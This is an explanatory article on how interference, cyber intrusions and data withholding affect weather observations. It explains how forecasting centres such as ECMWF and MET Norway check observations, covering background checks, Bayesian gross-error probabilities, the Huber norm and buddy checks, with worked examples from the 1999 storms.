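A missing observation is easy to overlook if nobody knows it should have arrived. Radio occultation is unusual because a centre can calculate in advance, from the satellites' orbits, when an observation should occur: when a navigation satellite rises or sets behind the Earth as viewed from the receiving satellite.

In *Assessing the impact of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Radio Occultation Measurements*, Parra Ortega (2024) compared the soundings received from EUMETSAT's Metop satellites with those that a EUMETSAT tool predicted they should have made. Between 2021 and 2024, both missing and degraded soundings clearly increased, particularly over Eastern Europe, in line with reports of interference linked to Russia's war in Ukraine.

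An earlier study of the same type of instrument found that interference did not significantly reduce the quality of the available soundings, but it did not examine whether there were fewer of them. Quality statistics based only on data that arrive can look normal while more and more data go missing.

The link between jamming and degraded soundings is good but incomplete. Parra Ortega compared five satellite missions for September 2022 and found that some were affected more than others. The locations with many degraded soundings suggested that other causes also contributed.

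More direct evidence comes from measuring radio power when a navigation satellite is so far behind the Earth that its signal cannot reach the sounder. Any extra power then probably comes from the ground. Wu (2024), in *GNSS Signal Jamming as Observed from Radio Occultation*, used this to monitor jamming and found that it had increased significantly in recent years. GPS World's *Recent GPS jamming in regions of geopolitical conflict* describes a NASA-supported study that applied the idea to small satellites run by the company Spire. In 2020 and 2021, the jamming was concentrated in the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East and northern Africa. It spread to northern Europe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

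The study's 2023 map has a blank patch inside the area of strong jamming because Spire's quality control had removed soundings with a weak signal. This protected users from bad soundings, but it also removed the data needed to measure the interference there. An analyst could have mistaken the blank patch for an absence of jamming, when the jamming there was strong.

Satellites also miss short bursts of interference. In *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration*, Boumeftah, Klimas and Karabulut Kurt (2026) tested detection with CYGNSS, a group of NASA satellites that estimate ocean winds from reflected GPS signals. They looked for raised noise in the part of each measurement that corresponds to a time before any reflection could arrive. In simulations based on the satellites' real tracks, the chance of a satellite passing within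 range of a five-minute transmission was 2 percent with one satellite and 11.5 percent with seven. The satellites observe only latitudes up to about 40 degrees, so they cannot monitor the Baltic.

### What the interference is aimed at

None of these accounts contains evidence that anyone was trying to change weather data. In the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, armies use cheap drones and guided weapons that depend on GPS, which gives their opponents a strong reason to jam it. Ieropoulos notes that Israel's armed forces have confirmed blocking GPS in their own country while they expected an Iranian attack. In northern Norway and Finland, the jamming that probably affected the balloons also disrupts airliners and rescue services.

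Some interference comes from space and reaches much further. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) traced scores of brief, powerful interference events over continental Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019 to a group of Russian early-warning satellites. Their evidence comes from navigation reference stations on the ground, so it doesn't show how many weather observations the events affected.

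The interference is deliberate, but the damage to weather data is a side effect. Someone trying to mislead a drone has no reason to make an airliner's weather report look plausible. A report from the Red Sea that is recorded as coming from the South Pacific is an obvious error, so catching it is a weak test of the checks.

### Radio noise in microwave measurements

Passive microwave satellites face a different problem, usually without any hostile intent. Their instruments measure the microwaves that the air, clouds and the Earth's surface emit naturally, and send out no signal of their own. Forecasting centres use these measurements to infer temperature, humidity and rain. The emissions are so weak that only satellites in low orbits can detect them, as the atmospheric scientist Kim Wood explained in Scientific American's *Hurricane Forecasters Lose Crucial Satellite Data, with Serious Implications*.

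A radar, a telephone network or a television satellite can easily transmit more power than the natural emission in the same band. A passive instrument measures the sum of the two, so the interference makes the scene look too warm. Moving to a quieter frequency is often impossible, because the useful frequencies depend on the physics of the molecules. Water vapour, for example, emits strongly near 23.8 GHz, close to frequencies that some countries have assigned to 5G. International rules reserve certain bands for passive measurements, but illegal transmitters and leakage from neighbouring bands still cause interference.

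Strong interference is fairly easy to flag. Natural emission usually changes smoothly from one frequency to the next, so software can look for a channel that is much warmer than its neighbours. Some instruments also divide a measurement into short time steps and narrow frequency bands, which lets the software remove the contaminated pieces and keep the rest. Software can also test whether the signal's values follow a bell curve, as natural thermal noise does but many artificial signals don't.

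Each test needs a threshold. A stricter one also discards good data, while a looser one lets weak interference through. Boumeftah and colleagues report that high terrain and inland water cause many false alarms over land on CYGNSS, which uses a statistical flag of this kind although it isn't a passive instrument. Near 23.8 GHz over the ocean, a slightly warm reading caused by interference can look just like slightly moister air. Flagged data are lost, and contaminated data that escape the flag contain errors that nobody introduced on purpose.

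### Intrusions and attacks on weather-service networks

In the autumn of 2014, intruders broke into computer systems at NOAA. NOAA confirmed in November that they had compromised four of its websites. In October, forecasters went without some of the agency's satellite data for about two days. NOAA attributed the gap at the time to unscheduled maintenance, but later said it had done this maintenance to contain the attack. It also said it had continued to deliver forecasts to the public.

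The known damage was an interruption in the data, and NOAA's own response caused at least part of it. NOAA would not say at the time whether the intruders had removed anything or left malicious software behind. No public finding shows that they altered observations. Any user can see a gap in the data, but ruling out small changes would require a comparison with intact originals.

In July 2014 the inspector general of the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent agency, had warned that connections between the satellite ground systems and other computer systems increased the risk of an attack. In August the same office found that high-risk vulnerabilities in the ground system for NOAA's newest polar-orbiting satellites had increased by more than 60 percent in about two years. In 2016 it concluded that the successful attack reflected longstanding deficiencies in NOAA's computer security. These audits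 assessed the defences and did not report any falsified weather data.

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer system with traffic so that legitimate users cannot reach it. In their February 2026 white paper, Mahendran and colleagues mention an attempted attack of this kind as an example of a threat to forecasting infrastructure. They point out that even a short interruption is a serious problem for ECMWF because it has to publish its forecasts every day without delay. Such an attack can delay data or make them unavailable, but it doesn't alter the measurements, and the white paper reports no falsified observations from the attempt.

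### The plan to withhold military satellite data

In 2025 hurricane forecasters nearly lost a large part of their microwave data because of a security concern, although no attack was known. The US Navy processed measurements from three military weather satellites and shared them with civilian forecasters. It announced that it would stop by 30 June, then moved the date to 31 July. According to Scientific American, the Navy cited cybersecurity concerns and said the processing system ran on an operating system too old to update.

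The satellites still worked, and the Space Force said military users would continue to receive the data, so the Navy was planning to withhold genuine measurements. The three satellites were half of the six that supplied this kind of microwave data for US forecasting. Microwaves pass through the tops of clouds, so forecasters can use them to see a storm's inner structure at night. James Franklin, a former head of the hurricane centre's forecasting unit, said such data can improve a model's starting position for a storm's centre by about 60 miles. He expected that without the data forecasters would miss at least one significant intensification that season by six to 12 hours. A spokesperson for the hurricane centre disagreed about how serious the loss was, calling the satellites one dataset among many.

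The Navy reversed the decision in late July, before the cut-off took effect, and agreed to keep sharing the data until the sensors failed or the programme ended in September 2026.

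## How do automatic checks judge a single observation?

Forecasting centres check each observation separately before they use it. The early checks use only the report itself to remove garbled messages and impossible values. Later checks compare the value with the background. A report that places an aircraft in the wrong ocean should fail one of these checks. A temperature reading that is a few degrees too high easily passes the early checks, and how the later checks treat it depends on a chosen threshold.

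This section describes the checks in roughly the same order as the observations part of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which covers the version of the physics-based system in operation since 12 May 2026. HIRLAM, a group of European weather services that shares a regional forecast model, lists much the same sequence.

### Format and position

An observation arrives as a coded message. Software checks the format and makes sure that the position, date and time are reasonable. It rejects any value that isn't on its list of expected measurements. The report must also be complete. For land stations and balloons, this includes the station's altitude, because an error in altitude looks like an error in pressure. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal (hPa) for every 8 metres of height.

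Fixed stations have some extra protection against false positions. ECMWF attaches the latitude, longitude and height from WMO's station database to each report. If the reported position differs from the database by more than 0.1 degrees (about 11 km of latitude), or the height by more than 5 metres, ECMWF uses the database values instead. It found that the database is usually right when the two disagree. ECMWF updates its own lists from this database every three months.

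A spoofed navigation signal therefore could not easily change the position ECMWF uses for a land station. But no database can supply the position of an aircraft in flight or a drifting buoy, so a false position can only be caught by a later check, which may find that the observed value doesn't fit the reported location.

### Limits, changes and consistency

Physical limits exclude values that the atmosphere cannot produce, such as a temperature of absolute zero. When ECMWF analyses humidity at two metres above the ground, it accepts only readings between 2 and 100 percent. But limits can easily be too tight. *Generic QC Filters*, documentation from the US Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation (JCSDA), contains an example that rejects every air temperature at or below 230 kelvin (−43 °C). The example only shows how to write such a rule. Applied worldwide, it would discard genuine readings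 from the Siberian winter and most of those from airliners at cruising altitude, where −55 °C is normal.

A climatological range is narrower because it depends on the place and season. A reading of 45 °C is plausible in Arizona in July but not in Finland in January. ECMWF's first checks on satellite data include climatological limits. The range has to extend beyond past observations to avoid rejecting real records, but this also lets some false values pass. The suspect reading of 21.9 °C at Charles de Gaulle airport was warm for the day but not unusual for Paris in April.

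Another test compares a reading with the previous one from the same instrument. On minute-by-minute data, this test could have flagged the Paris sensor, which warmed by 5 °C in 12 minutes. It is much weaker on hourly data, because a passing front can change the temperature by several degrees in an hour.

ECMWF's generic screening steps don't include a separate test of this kind, but comparing observations with the background partly serves the same purpose. The background is a forecast that changes through the day, and the system sorts observations into 15-minute slots to compare them with it. If the model forecasts a cold front at 15:00, the background temperature drops then, and a thermometer that stays warm shows a growing departure.

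ECMWF also monitors whole streams of data for changes. In 2008 it began issuing automatic warnings when the quality or availability of satellite data changed suddenly, and it later extended them to in situ measurements (Dahoui, Bormann and Isaksen, 2014, *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF*).

Consistency checks compare physically related variables. ECMWF removes two-metre reports in which the air is colder than its dew point, the temperature at which its water vapour begins to condense, because this is physically impossible. It accepts snow depths up to 140 cm where the background temperature is below 8 °C, but only up to 70 cm where it is warmer. It rejects an aircraft report of zero wind if the background wind exceeds 5 m/s, presumably because the zero is more likely to mean a missing measurement than still air.

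These checks work best when only one number is wrong. If someone heats the air around a station, as may have happened at Charles de Gaulle, the temperature and humidity remain consistent with each other, so a dew-point test would probably pass the reading.

ECMWF sometimes repairs a value instead of rejecting it. Reports from Boeing 787s can contain a fault that reverses the north–south part of the wind when the wind blows from the south. If the background has 10 m/s from the south and the aircraft reports 10 m/s from the north, ECMWF changes the sign of the reported value. Reports often don't identify the aircraft type, so ECMWF cannot restrict the repair to 787s and decides solely by how much better the reversed wind fits the background.

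### Lists of excluded stations

Some stations are wrong so often that checking each reading is a waste of effort. ECMWF keeps a two-part blocklist. The first part, which rarely changes, sets out which types of data, variables and heights the system uses. The second names stations that have recently been too noisy or too biased compared with the background. Staff normally submit changes to this part in the second week of each month.

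The blocklist removes a lot of persistent error. Tavolato and Isaksen found in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (2014) that pressure reports from tropical airports fitted a smooth statistical curve well when blocklisted stations were left out. Including those stations added humps of large departures on both sides of the curve. ECMWF also looks automatically for excluded stations whose data have improved for long enough to be worth using again.

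A station can fail such a rule even when its instrument works correctly. In narrow Alpine valleys, the ground in the forecast model is often higher than the real valley floor, and Tavolato and Isaksen traced many pressure departures of five to ten standard deviations to this mismatch. ECMWF excludes two-metre temperatures from stations more than 300 metres above or below the model's terrain.

For detecting corruption, accepting a false reading is a more important mistake than rejecting a true one. A monthly list based on stations' past performance does not help catch a false reading from a station that had been reliable until then.

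### The background check

An observation that gets this far has a plausible value and comes from a station in good standing. The background check then tests the size of its departure:

reject if |departure| > k × √(σ_o² + σ_b²)

As before, σ_o and σ_b are the standard deviations of the observation and background errors. A departure contains both errors, and the variances of independent errors add, so the square root of their sum gives the typical size of a departure when nothing is wrong. The check allows departures up to k times this size.

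In the earlier example, the departure was 5 °C and both standard deviations were 1 °C. The typical departure is then √2, or about 1.4 °C, so the observed departure is about 3.5 times the typical one. The check rejects the reading if k = 3, which sets the limit at 4.2 °C, but accepts it if k = 4, which sets the limit at 5.7 °C.

ECMWF uses this formula for the two-metre temperatures from which it estimates the state of the soil and snow. The data assimilation part of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives k = 3, a background error of 1.5 °C and an observation error of 2 °C, so the limit is 7.5 °C. A 5 °C departure is two standard deviations and passes. If that station were the only one, it would move the analysis by 36 percent of the departure, or 1.8 °C. In practice, ECMWF uses up to 50 nearby observations, and the others would reduce its effect.

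ECMWF's main assimilation system grades each observation by the size of its departure. Under the standard limits for temperature, wind and humidity, an observation is "probably correct" beyond three standard deviations, "probably incorrect" beyond four and "incorrect" beyond five. For surface pressure, the limits are 3.5, five and six. The system normally rejects only "incorrect" observations. Many non-satellite observations now have far wider limits because ECMWF handles their outliers differently.

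The limit in degrees also changes with the weather. ECMWF estimates the background error for most variables from the spread of an ensemble of data assimilations, so the estimate is larger where the forecast is uncertain. If σ_b rises from 1 to 2 °C in the example, the typical departure becomes 2.2 °C, and the reading that failed at k = 3 passes. For the most detailed infrared satellite instruments, ECMWF sets the background error to 3 °C, which it calls a severe overestimate for most of their channels. This makes the background check on those data very loose.

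Until recently, ECMWF ran this check once, before assimilation began. The 2026 version repeats the check during assimilation, each time against the latest estimate. A correct reading that failed at first can therefore pass later, once other observations have improved the estimate.

### What a strict limit costs

A larger k rejects fewer good observations but misses more errors. If good departures follow a bell curve, k = 3 rejects 0.27 percent of them. ECMWF has roughly 60 million observations a day available after quality control. For that many observations, k = 3 would reject about 160,000 good values a day, and k = 4 would reject about 4,000.

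Now suppose that a thermometer reads 5 °C too warm, and the standard deviations of both ordinary errors are still 1 °C. The departure averages 5 °C but varies with the ordinary errors, so it sometimes falls below the limit. The check catches the false reading about 70 percent of the time with k = 3, but only 32 percent with k = 4.

The choice is harder because real departures don't follow a bell curve closely. Many of the largest occur in severe weather, when the forecast is wrong and the instruments are right.

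Two small, intense storms struck Europe in December 1999. Lothar crossed France into Germany on 26 December, and Martin reached the French coast the next day. Both countries had dense networks of good pressure stations, and readings from neighbouring stations supported one another. But the forecasts had made the storms too weak, so the lowest and most informative readings differed most from the forecasts.

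The limits were fairly tight. For surface pressure, Tavolato and Isaksen gave a typical limit of about 6 hPa in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (2010) and about 4 hPa in their 2014 paper. Either limit is too small for observations at the centre of a storm that the forecast has missed.

ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced later with the same kind of quality control, rejected most of the pressure readings near Martin's centre. One of them was the lowest reading at 18:00 UTC on 27 December, 963.5 hPa. An analysis by hand showed that all the French readings were correct. Without the rejected readings, ERA-Interim placed the storm too far east.

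When the background is wrong, the readings that could correct it are the ones that differ from it most, so the check tends to remove them and the analysis repeats the forecast's error. The European Space Agency lecture *Intro to quality control and bias correction of observations* illustrates this with a storm forecast at the right strength but in the wrong place. Winds circle a low-pressure centre, so a station between the forecast position and the true one can measure a wind almost opposite to the background.

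False rejections can also worsen forecasts for distant regions. In early June 2008, five-day forecasts for Europe from several weather centres were exceptionally poor. Tavolato and Isaksen link ECMWF's failure mainly to the background check, which had rejected balloon and aircraft observations high over North America. Most of these had failed the check by only a small margin. When ECMWF reran the case with all the rejected observations included, the European forecast improved drastically.

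### Treating a gross error as a probability

A fixed limit can treat nearly identical readings very differently. With k = 3 in the example, a reading with a departure of 4.2 °C keeps its full weight, while one with a departure of 4.3 °C gets no weight. In 1988 Lorenc and Hammon published a method that instead calculates how likely a gross error is. JCSDA recommends their paper as a guide to the practical method and includes a version of the method in its software.

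The method uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It allows two possibilities. Either the instrument worked normally, and the departure comes from a bell curve, or the reading contains a gross error and carries no information, so that any value in a wide range is equally likely. Let P be the share of such readings that have gross errors, known from past data. Let N be the height of the bell curve at the observed departure, and F the height of the flat distribution. Then:

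probability of gross error = P × F / (P × F + (1 − P) × N)

Suppose that 1 percent of readings from this type of station have gross errors, spread evenly over a range of 20 °C, and that both ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The probability of a gross error is then 9 percent for a departure of 4 °C, 48 percent for 5 °C and 94 percent for 6 °C. The centre still has to choose a threshold for rejecting readings, but the threshold is now a probability, which means the same thing for a balloon as for a buoy.

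The instrument's record matters a great deal in the middle of this range. If 5 percent of its readings have gross errors, the probability that a reading with a 5 °C departure has one rises from 48 to 83 percent. The 5 percent rate comes from the history of ordinary faults, so it is a poor guide to how often anyone falsifies a reading or what value they would choose.

### Variational quality control

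The same idea can work inside data assimilation, where it reduces an observation's weight gradually. The basic analysis formula cannot do this because its weights don't depend on the observed value, as Holm points out in *Variational Quality Control* (2014), an ECMWF training lecture.

Andersson and Järvinen described ECMWF's solution in 1999. 4D-Var, the centre's assimilation method, works towards the analysis in several rounds. In the version that ECMWF uses, the system calculates the probability of gross error from the estimate it has reached so far:

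probability of gross error = γ / (γ + e^(−J))

J = ½ × ((observation − value from the current estimate) / σ_o)²

γ = [P / (2l)] / [(1 − P) / √(2π)]

P is again the share of gross errors in past data, and 2l is the width of their range in observation-error standard deviations. The observation's weight is multiplied by one minus the probability that it is a gross error. When the observation is close to the estimate, J is small, e^(−J) is much larger than γ, and the weight stays near one. As the difference grows, e^(−J) shrinks rapidly and the weight drops towards zero.

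ECMWF records an observation as rejected in its statistics when the probability of gross error exceeds 0.75, but keeps it in the calculation at less than a quarter of its normal weight. The observation can regain weight in a later round if the data around it move the estimate closer to it, so the method partly tests each observation against its neighbours.

This softened the edge but did not remove it. With P at 1 percent and a range of 20 standard deviations, an observation three standard deviations from the estimate keeps 90 percent of its weight, one four away keeps 21 percent, and one five away keeps almost none. The correct readings from the December 1999 storms would have had little influence even if they had passed the background check, unless other data had first moved the estimate closer to them.

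### The Huber norm

The flat distribution is based on the assumption that outliers carry no information. Tavolato and Isaksen tested this assumption against 18 months of ECMWF's departures from 2006 and 2007. If most large departures came from random gross errors, their number would level off at some distance from zero. For almost every type of observation, the number kept falling roughly exponentially. They concluded that most outliers contain useful information.

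They did find a few real gross errors. From March to May 2007, reports from Chinese aircraft gave temperatures above freezing with a minus sign, so that 10 °C became −10 °C, and the distribution of large negative departures was nearly flat. They suspect such errors have become rare because machines now produce most reports and don't swap digits as people do. A faulty automatic station is usually wrong all the time, so the blocklist can deal with it.

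One weakness of this evidence is that departures combine errors in the observation and the background. Tavolato and Isaksen assumed that the background's errors follow a bell curve and attributed the rest to the observations. If the forecasts were sometimes badly wrong, as in the storms, part of the exponential tail comes from forecast errors. This hardly weakens their case for keeping outliers, since a bad forecast is a good reason to keep an observation that disagrees with it.

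Their replacement was the Huber norm, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Let r be the difference between the observation and the current estimate, divided by σ_o. Ordinary data assimilation gives each observation a penalty of r² and looks for the estimate with the smallest total. The Huber norm does this only up to a transition point c, and beyond it the penalty grows in a straight line:

penalty = r² if |r| ≤ c

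penalty = 2c|r| − c² if |r| > c

The weight is the new penalty divided by the old one, which equals (2c|r| − c²)/r² beyond the transition point. Tavolato and Isaksen fitted c separately for each type of data and each side of the curve. For balloon temperatures in the stratosphere, c was 1.8 on one side and 1.5 on the other. The table compares the weights for c = 1 with those of the older method, using the same illustrative settings as before.

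| Distance from the estimate, in observation-error standard deviations | Weight, older method | Weight, Huber norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.19 |

The Huber norm is stricter with moderate outliers and more lenient with extreme ones. An observation's pull on the analysis is its weight times its distance. For c = 1 this pull never exceeds two, so a single absurd reading can do only limited harm. Several outliers that agree can still move the analysis, and their weights grow as it approaches them.

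ECMWF adopted the method on 8 September 2009 for most non-satellite temperature, wind and pressure data. It left out humidity data because their departures have an awkward distribution, and satellite data because a strict limit is useful when cloud and rain contaminate some channels.

ECMWF widened the background check from about five standard deviations to about 15 because an extreme value could no longer ruin the analysis. It now rejects land-station reports only beyond 18. If the observation and background errors are both about 0.5 hPa, a pressure reading must differ from the background by nearly 13 hPa to be rejected. For these data, the background check now removes only wildly wrong values, and less extreme outliers stay in the analysis with reduced weight.

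ECMWF also lowered the assumed observation errors by about 20 percent on average, because they now described only the good data in the centre of the curve. This gives observations near the background more influence, whether they are right or slightly wrong. In the example with both errors at 1 °C, lowering σ_o to 0.8 °C raises the observation's share of the analysis from 50 to 61 percent.

For two-metre temperatures, ECMWF's main system can instead increase the assumed observation error, σ_o, in proportion when the departure is larger than its typical size. In the example, a 5 °C departure raises σ_o from 1 to 3.5 °C, and the analysis moves by 0.4 °C instead of 2.5 °C. ECMWF needed this to prevent excessive corrections, particularly in high-latitude winters, but it would reduce the effect of a falsified reading of that size just as much.

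### What the change did

Tavolato and Isaksen reran the 1999 storms with the Huber norm. For Martin, every pressure reading in the area had at least 16 percent of its full weight. The storm's centre moved west, which agreed well with the stations, and its pressure dropped significantly.

The gain for Lothar was much smaller. The lowest pressure measured at any station was 962.4 hPa, while ERA-Interim had 978.0 hPa. With the same model and resolution, the Huber norm lowered this to 976.9 hPa. Finer resolution lowered it to 974.3 hPa, still about 12 hPa too high. Rejected observations were thus only a small part of the problem. Quality control could not make up for the model's grid, which was too coarse to represent such a compact storm.

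The new method also produced lower central pressures in the analyses of three tropical cyclones, including Hurricane Ike in 2008. Over three ordinary months of 2008, forecasts improved slightly in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics and stayed about the same in the Southern.

The researchers also published a table of both systems' rejection rates for 15 November to 31 December 2008. For balloons and aircraft, the table covers altitudes from about 1 to 16 km.

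| Observation | Rejected by background check, old | Same, Huber norm | Weight below 25 percent, old | Same, Huber norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-station pressure | 0.58% | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.42% |
| Airport pressure | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Ship pressure | 0.94% | 0.17% | 0.97% | 2.56% |
| Ship wind | 0.77% | 0.02% | 0.43% | 5.44% |
| Buoy wind | 4.05% | 0.77% | 1.56% | 6.63% |
| Balloon temperature | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.66% | 0.70% |
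| Aircraft temperature | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

Land stations sent about 5.4 million pressure readings in that period. The old check rejected about 31,000 of them and the new one about 10,000. Many of the readings the new check accepted then received a low weight. For winds from ships and buoys, the new system reduced the influence of more observations than the old one did, because it starts lowering weights at smaller departures.

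For balloon temperatures, the typical rejection limit rose from 3.3 to 15.8 °C. The old system would have rejected a reading that was 5 °C off, but the new one keeps it and gives it less than a quarter of its normal weight.

These rejection rates show how often observations disagreed with the forecast, but nobody knows how many of the rejected observations were wrong. ECMWF leaves out a far larger share of its data in total. Today about 10 percent of all data, and about 40 percent of non-satellite reports, remain in use after screening. Thinning, the removal of duplicate reports and the blocklist probably account for most of the difference.

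### A wrong station that got in

Looser limits are riskiest where a station has no neighbours. While testing the Huber norm on data from December 1999, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station that reported its pressure every hour with an almost constant error of 18 hPa. Somebody had very likely recorded the station's altitude wrongly.

At first even the relaxed check rejected almost all of the station's readings. On 26 December the departures happened to shrink a little, and a few readings barely passed. Each had little weight, but they came hourly and all had the same error, so together they pulled the analysis towards the false pressure. The next background started from that analysis, so it was closer to the station's readings and the next departures were smaller. After four more assimilation cycles, the background had moved by about 8 hPa.

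Then ECMWF's automatic correction for biased pressure stations took effect. It estimated the station's bias by comparing its reports with the background, which was already wrong, and arrived at 9 hPa, half the true error. From then on the corrected reports agreed with the background, and the analysis stayed 9 hPa too low.

The fault arose because the bias correction only covered errors up to 15 hPa. That had been enough while the background check was tight, but nobody extended the range when the check was loosened. With a range of 25 hPa, the system corrected the station by 17 hPa and used its data safely. The researchers noticed the fault only because they could compare the analysis with a second one made without the new quality control.

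## How do buddy checks compare an observation with its neighbours?

The background check compares an observation with a forecast, so it works badly when the forecast is wrong. A buddy check compares the observation with nearby observations instead. Weather usually changes gradually from place to place, so a correct reading should roughly agree with its neighbours. If a thermometer reads 5 °C above the forecast and the stations around it do too, the forecast is probably wrong. If only that thermometer does, the reading is probably wrong, which is why people suspected the sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport.

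### One station and five neighbours

A station might read 22.0 °C while five stations around it read 16.6, 17.1, 16.9, 17.3 and 17.1 °C. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) checks such readings with free software called TITAN. Båserud, Lussana and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations*.

The software first chooses the neighbours. For hourly temperatures in Scandinavia, TITAN draws a square box 3 km in size around the station and requires at least four other readings inside it. A box this small is practical only where many people own private weather stations. *WeatherReal* (2024), a collection of station data for testing forecast models, accepts neighbours up to 300 km away and up to 500 metres higher or lower, and requires at least three.

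TITAN then adjusts the neighbours' temperatures for height, assuming that air cools by 0.65 °C for every 100 metres. A reading of 15.3 °C from a neighbour 200 metres higher therefore counts as 16.6 °C. Suppose the five values above already include this adjustment.

The predicted value is the neighbours' average, 17.0 °C. TITAN leaves the tested reading out of this average because a false value would pull the average towards itself. Averaging all six readings would give 17.8 °C and reduce the difference from 5.0 to 4.2 °C.

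Next, the software compares the difference with the neighbours' standard deviation, which is 0.26 °C. The reading is about 19 standard deviations from their average. TITAN flags any temperature more than two standard deviations from the average, a limit its developers found by trial and error. The reading would also fail an early version of MET Norway's checks on private stations, which allowed five.

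Five neighbours can agree closely by chance, which makes the limit too strict. Two standard deviations are only 0.53 °C here, so a correct reading of 17.6 °C would also fail. *olympian*, a code library for checking weather data, lets users set a minimum standard deviation for the check. A minimum of 1 °C raises the limit to 2 °C, so 17.6 °C passes and 22.0 °C still fails.

Finally, the software removes the flagged reading and repeats the check, because one bad value distorts the tests of the stations around it. When TITAN first tests one of the stations at 17.1 °C, the 22.0 °C reading is among its neighbours and raises their standard deviation to 2.3 °C. The station could then be wrong by more than 4 °C and still pass. In the next round, without the 22.0 °C reading, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 °C. TITAN runs two rounds for temperature and up to ten for rain.

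Rain needs a different comparison because most gauges read zero most of the time. One of TITAN's tests compares only whether gauges recorded rain, meaning at least 0.1 mm in the hour. It requires ten neighbours within a 10 km box and flags a gauge if all of them have the opposite result. A gauge that someone covered during widespread rain should fail this test if it has enough neighbours.

Ships have no fixed neighbours. The marine-qc package, which checks marine reports, groups observations into boxes of one degree of latitude and longitude and five days, according to its *Buddy check* documentation. It compares each box with nearby boxes up to ten days earlier or later, using differences from normal conditions instead of raw values.

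### Predicting the value with an analysis

A plain average gives a nearby station the same weight as one at the edge of the box. In 1981 Lorenc described a better prediction, which ECMWF used in its operational system. Data assimilation already weights observations by distance and reliability, so the system can estimate the weather at a station without using that station's reading, then compare the estimate with the reading.

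This also lets different kinds of observation support each other. Lorenc's method analysed wind together with the heights of pressure levels in the atmosphere. Wind reports from ships, for example, can confirm that an unusually low pressure reading nearby is real. The drawback is that each observation needs a separate calculation, so TITAN runs the simple buddy check first to reduce the number of readings.

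### Complex quality control

A sequence of checks normally stops at the first failure, so the remaining checks never run. In 1988 Lev Gandin proposed a method, which he called complex quality control, of running every check and recording the size of each discrepancy before deciding what to do with the observation. He designed it for a time when people still entered and copied many reports by hand, and typing errors are often easy to correct once the software has located them.

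In weather balloon reports, the sizes of the discrepancies across several checks together identify the wrong number and its correction. Each report gives the height and temperature at standard pressure levels. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the temperatures determine how thick the layer between two levels should be. If a wrong digit makes one height 100 metres too large, the layer below appears 100 metres too thick and the layer above 100 metres too thin. The neighbouring balloons and the background also differ from the report by about 100 metres at that level but agree with it elsewhere.

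Collins and Gandin (1995) report in *Complex Quality Control of Rawinsonde Heights and Temperatures* that the US National Meteorological Center began using such a system for balloon heights and temperatures in 1991. TITAN still runs its tests in sequence, and a reading that fails one test skips the rest. Båserud and colleagues mention as an interesting alternative running the tests in parallel, with each giving a probability that the reading is bad.

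### Limits that follow the weather

As in the background check, a fixed limit is too strict in a storm, when neighbouring stations differ more than usual. In *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000) solved this for a NASA assimilation system by recalculating the limit from the surrounding data each time.

Their method begins with a strict background check, which rejects nothing. It marks observations as suspect if their departures exceed two standard deviations, which should happen to about 4.5 percent of good data. The other observations are the buddies. The system predicts each suspect's departure from those of its buddies and measures how variable the buddies are. If errors at different places were independent, the calculation would be:

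α² = average of (buddy's departure / its expected size)²

limit = 3 × α × expected error of the prediction

The full calculation also accounts for correlations between nearby departures. Suppose the expected error of a pressure prediction is 1 hPa. On a quiet day, the buddies' departures might be half their expected size, so α is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5 hPa. In a storm, they might be 1.5 times their expected size, so α is 1.5 and the limit rises to 4.5 hPa. With very few buddies, α would be unreliable, so the method can keep it close to one.

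Suspects that pass become buddies for the next round, and the process repeats until no more pass, usually after three to six rounds. Only buddies affect the limit, because otherwise a few wildly wrong values would increase α and pass the check.

The results for January 2000 show how many suspects the neighbours cleared.

| Observation | Marked suspect by background check | Rejected by buddy check |
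|---|---|---|
| Land-station pressure | 9.41% | 1.22% |
| Ship pressure | 4.78% | 0.88% |
| Buoy wind | 5.10% | 1.84% |
| Balloon wind | 6.34% | 1.90% |
| Aircraft wind | 8.18% | 1.67% |

Dee and colleagues also tested the method on Martin, the second of the December 1999 storms. At 18:00 UTC on 27 December, the three lowest pressure readings in their system averaged 968.8 hPa. With fixed limits, the buddy check rejected the most important readings near the centre, and the lowest pressure in the analysis was 978.8 hPa. With adaptive limits, it accepted almost all of them, and the lowest pressure was 973.6 hPa. Six hours earlier, the adaptive check had rejected only one report, from a ship that gave 879.8 hPa, which is one digit away from a plausible 979.8.

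The adaptive check still made mistakes. As the storm moved inland, a station on the French coast reported 971.3 hPa at 17:00, 976.8 hPa at 18:00 and 982.8 hPa at 19:00. The first reading was probably right, but the check rejected it. The system treated all observations within six hours as simultaneous, so even the station's own later reports appeared to contradict the first. Earlier that day, the check had rejected seven ship reports of rapidly falling pressure that were probably accurate too. Winds at nearby buoys were turning as they would around a new storm, but the check couldn't use this evidence because it compared pressure reports only with other pressure reports.

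Raising the starting limit from two to three standard deviations reduced the number of suspect observations at 18:00 from 186 to 111 but changed none of the final decisions.

### The spatial consistency test

TITAN's most effective check for temperature is the spatial consistency test. Lussana, Salvati and Uboldi (2009) had described a version for the Alps, where height matters as much as distance. TITAN divides Scandinavia into boxes of about 100 by 100 km and fits a curve of temperature against height to the stations in each box. It then adjusts the curve's value at a station towards the nearest readings, again without the station's own reading. The result is a prediction with an estimated error, and the test calculates a score:

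score = (observation − prediction)² / (error variance of prediction + error variance of observation)

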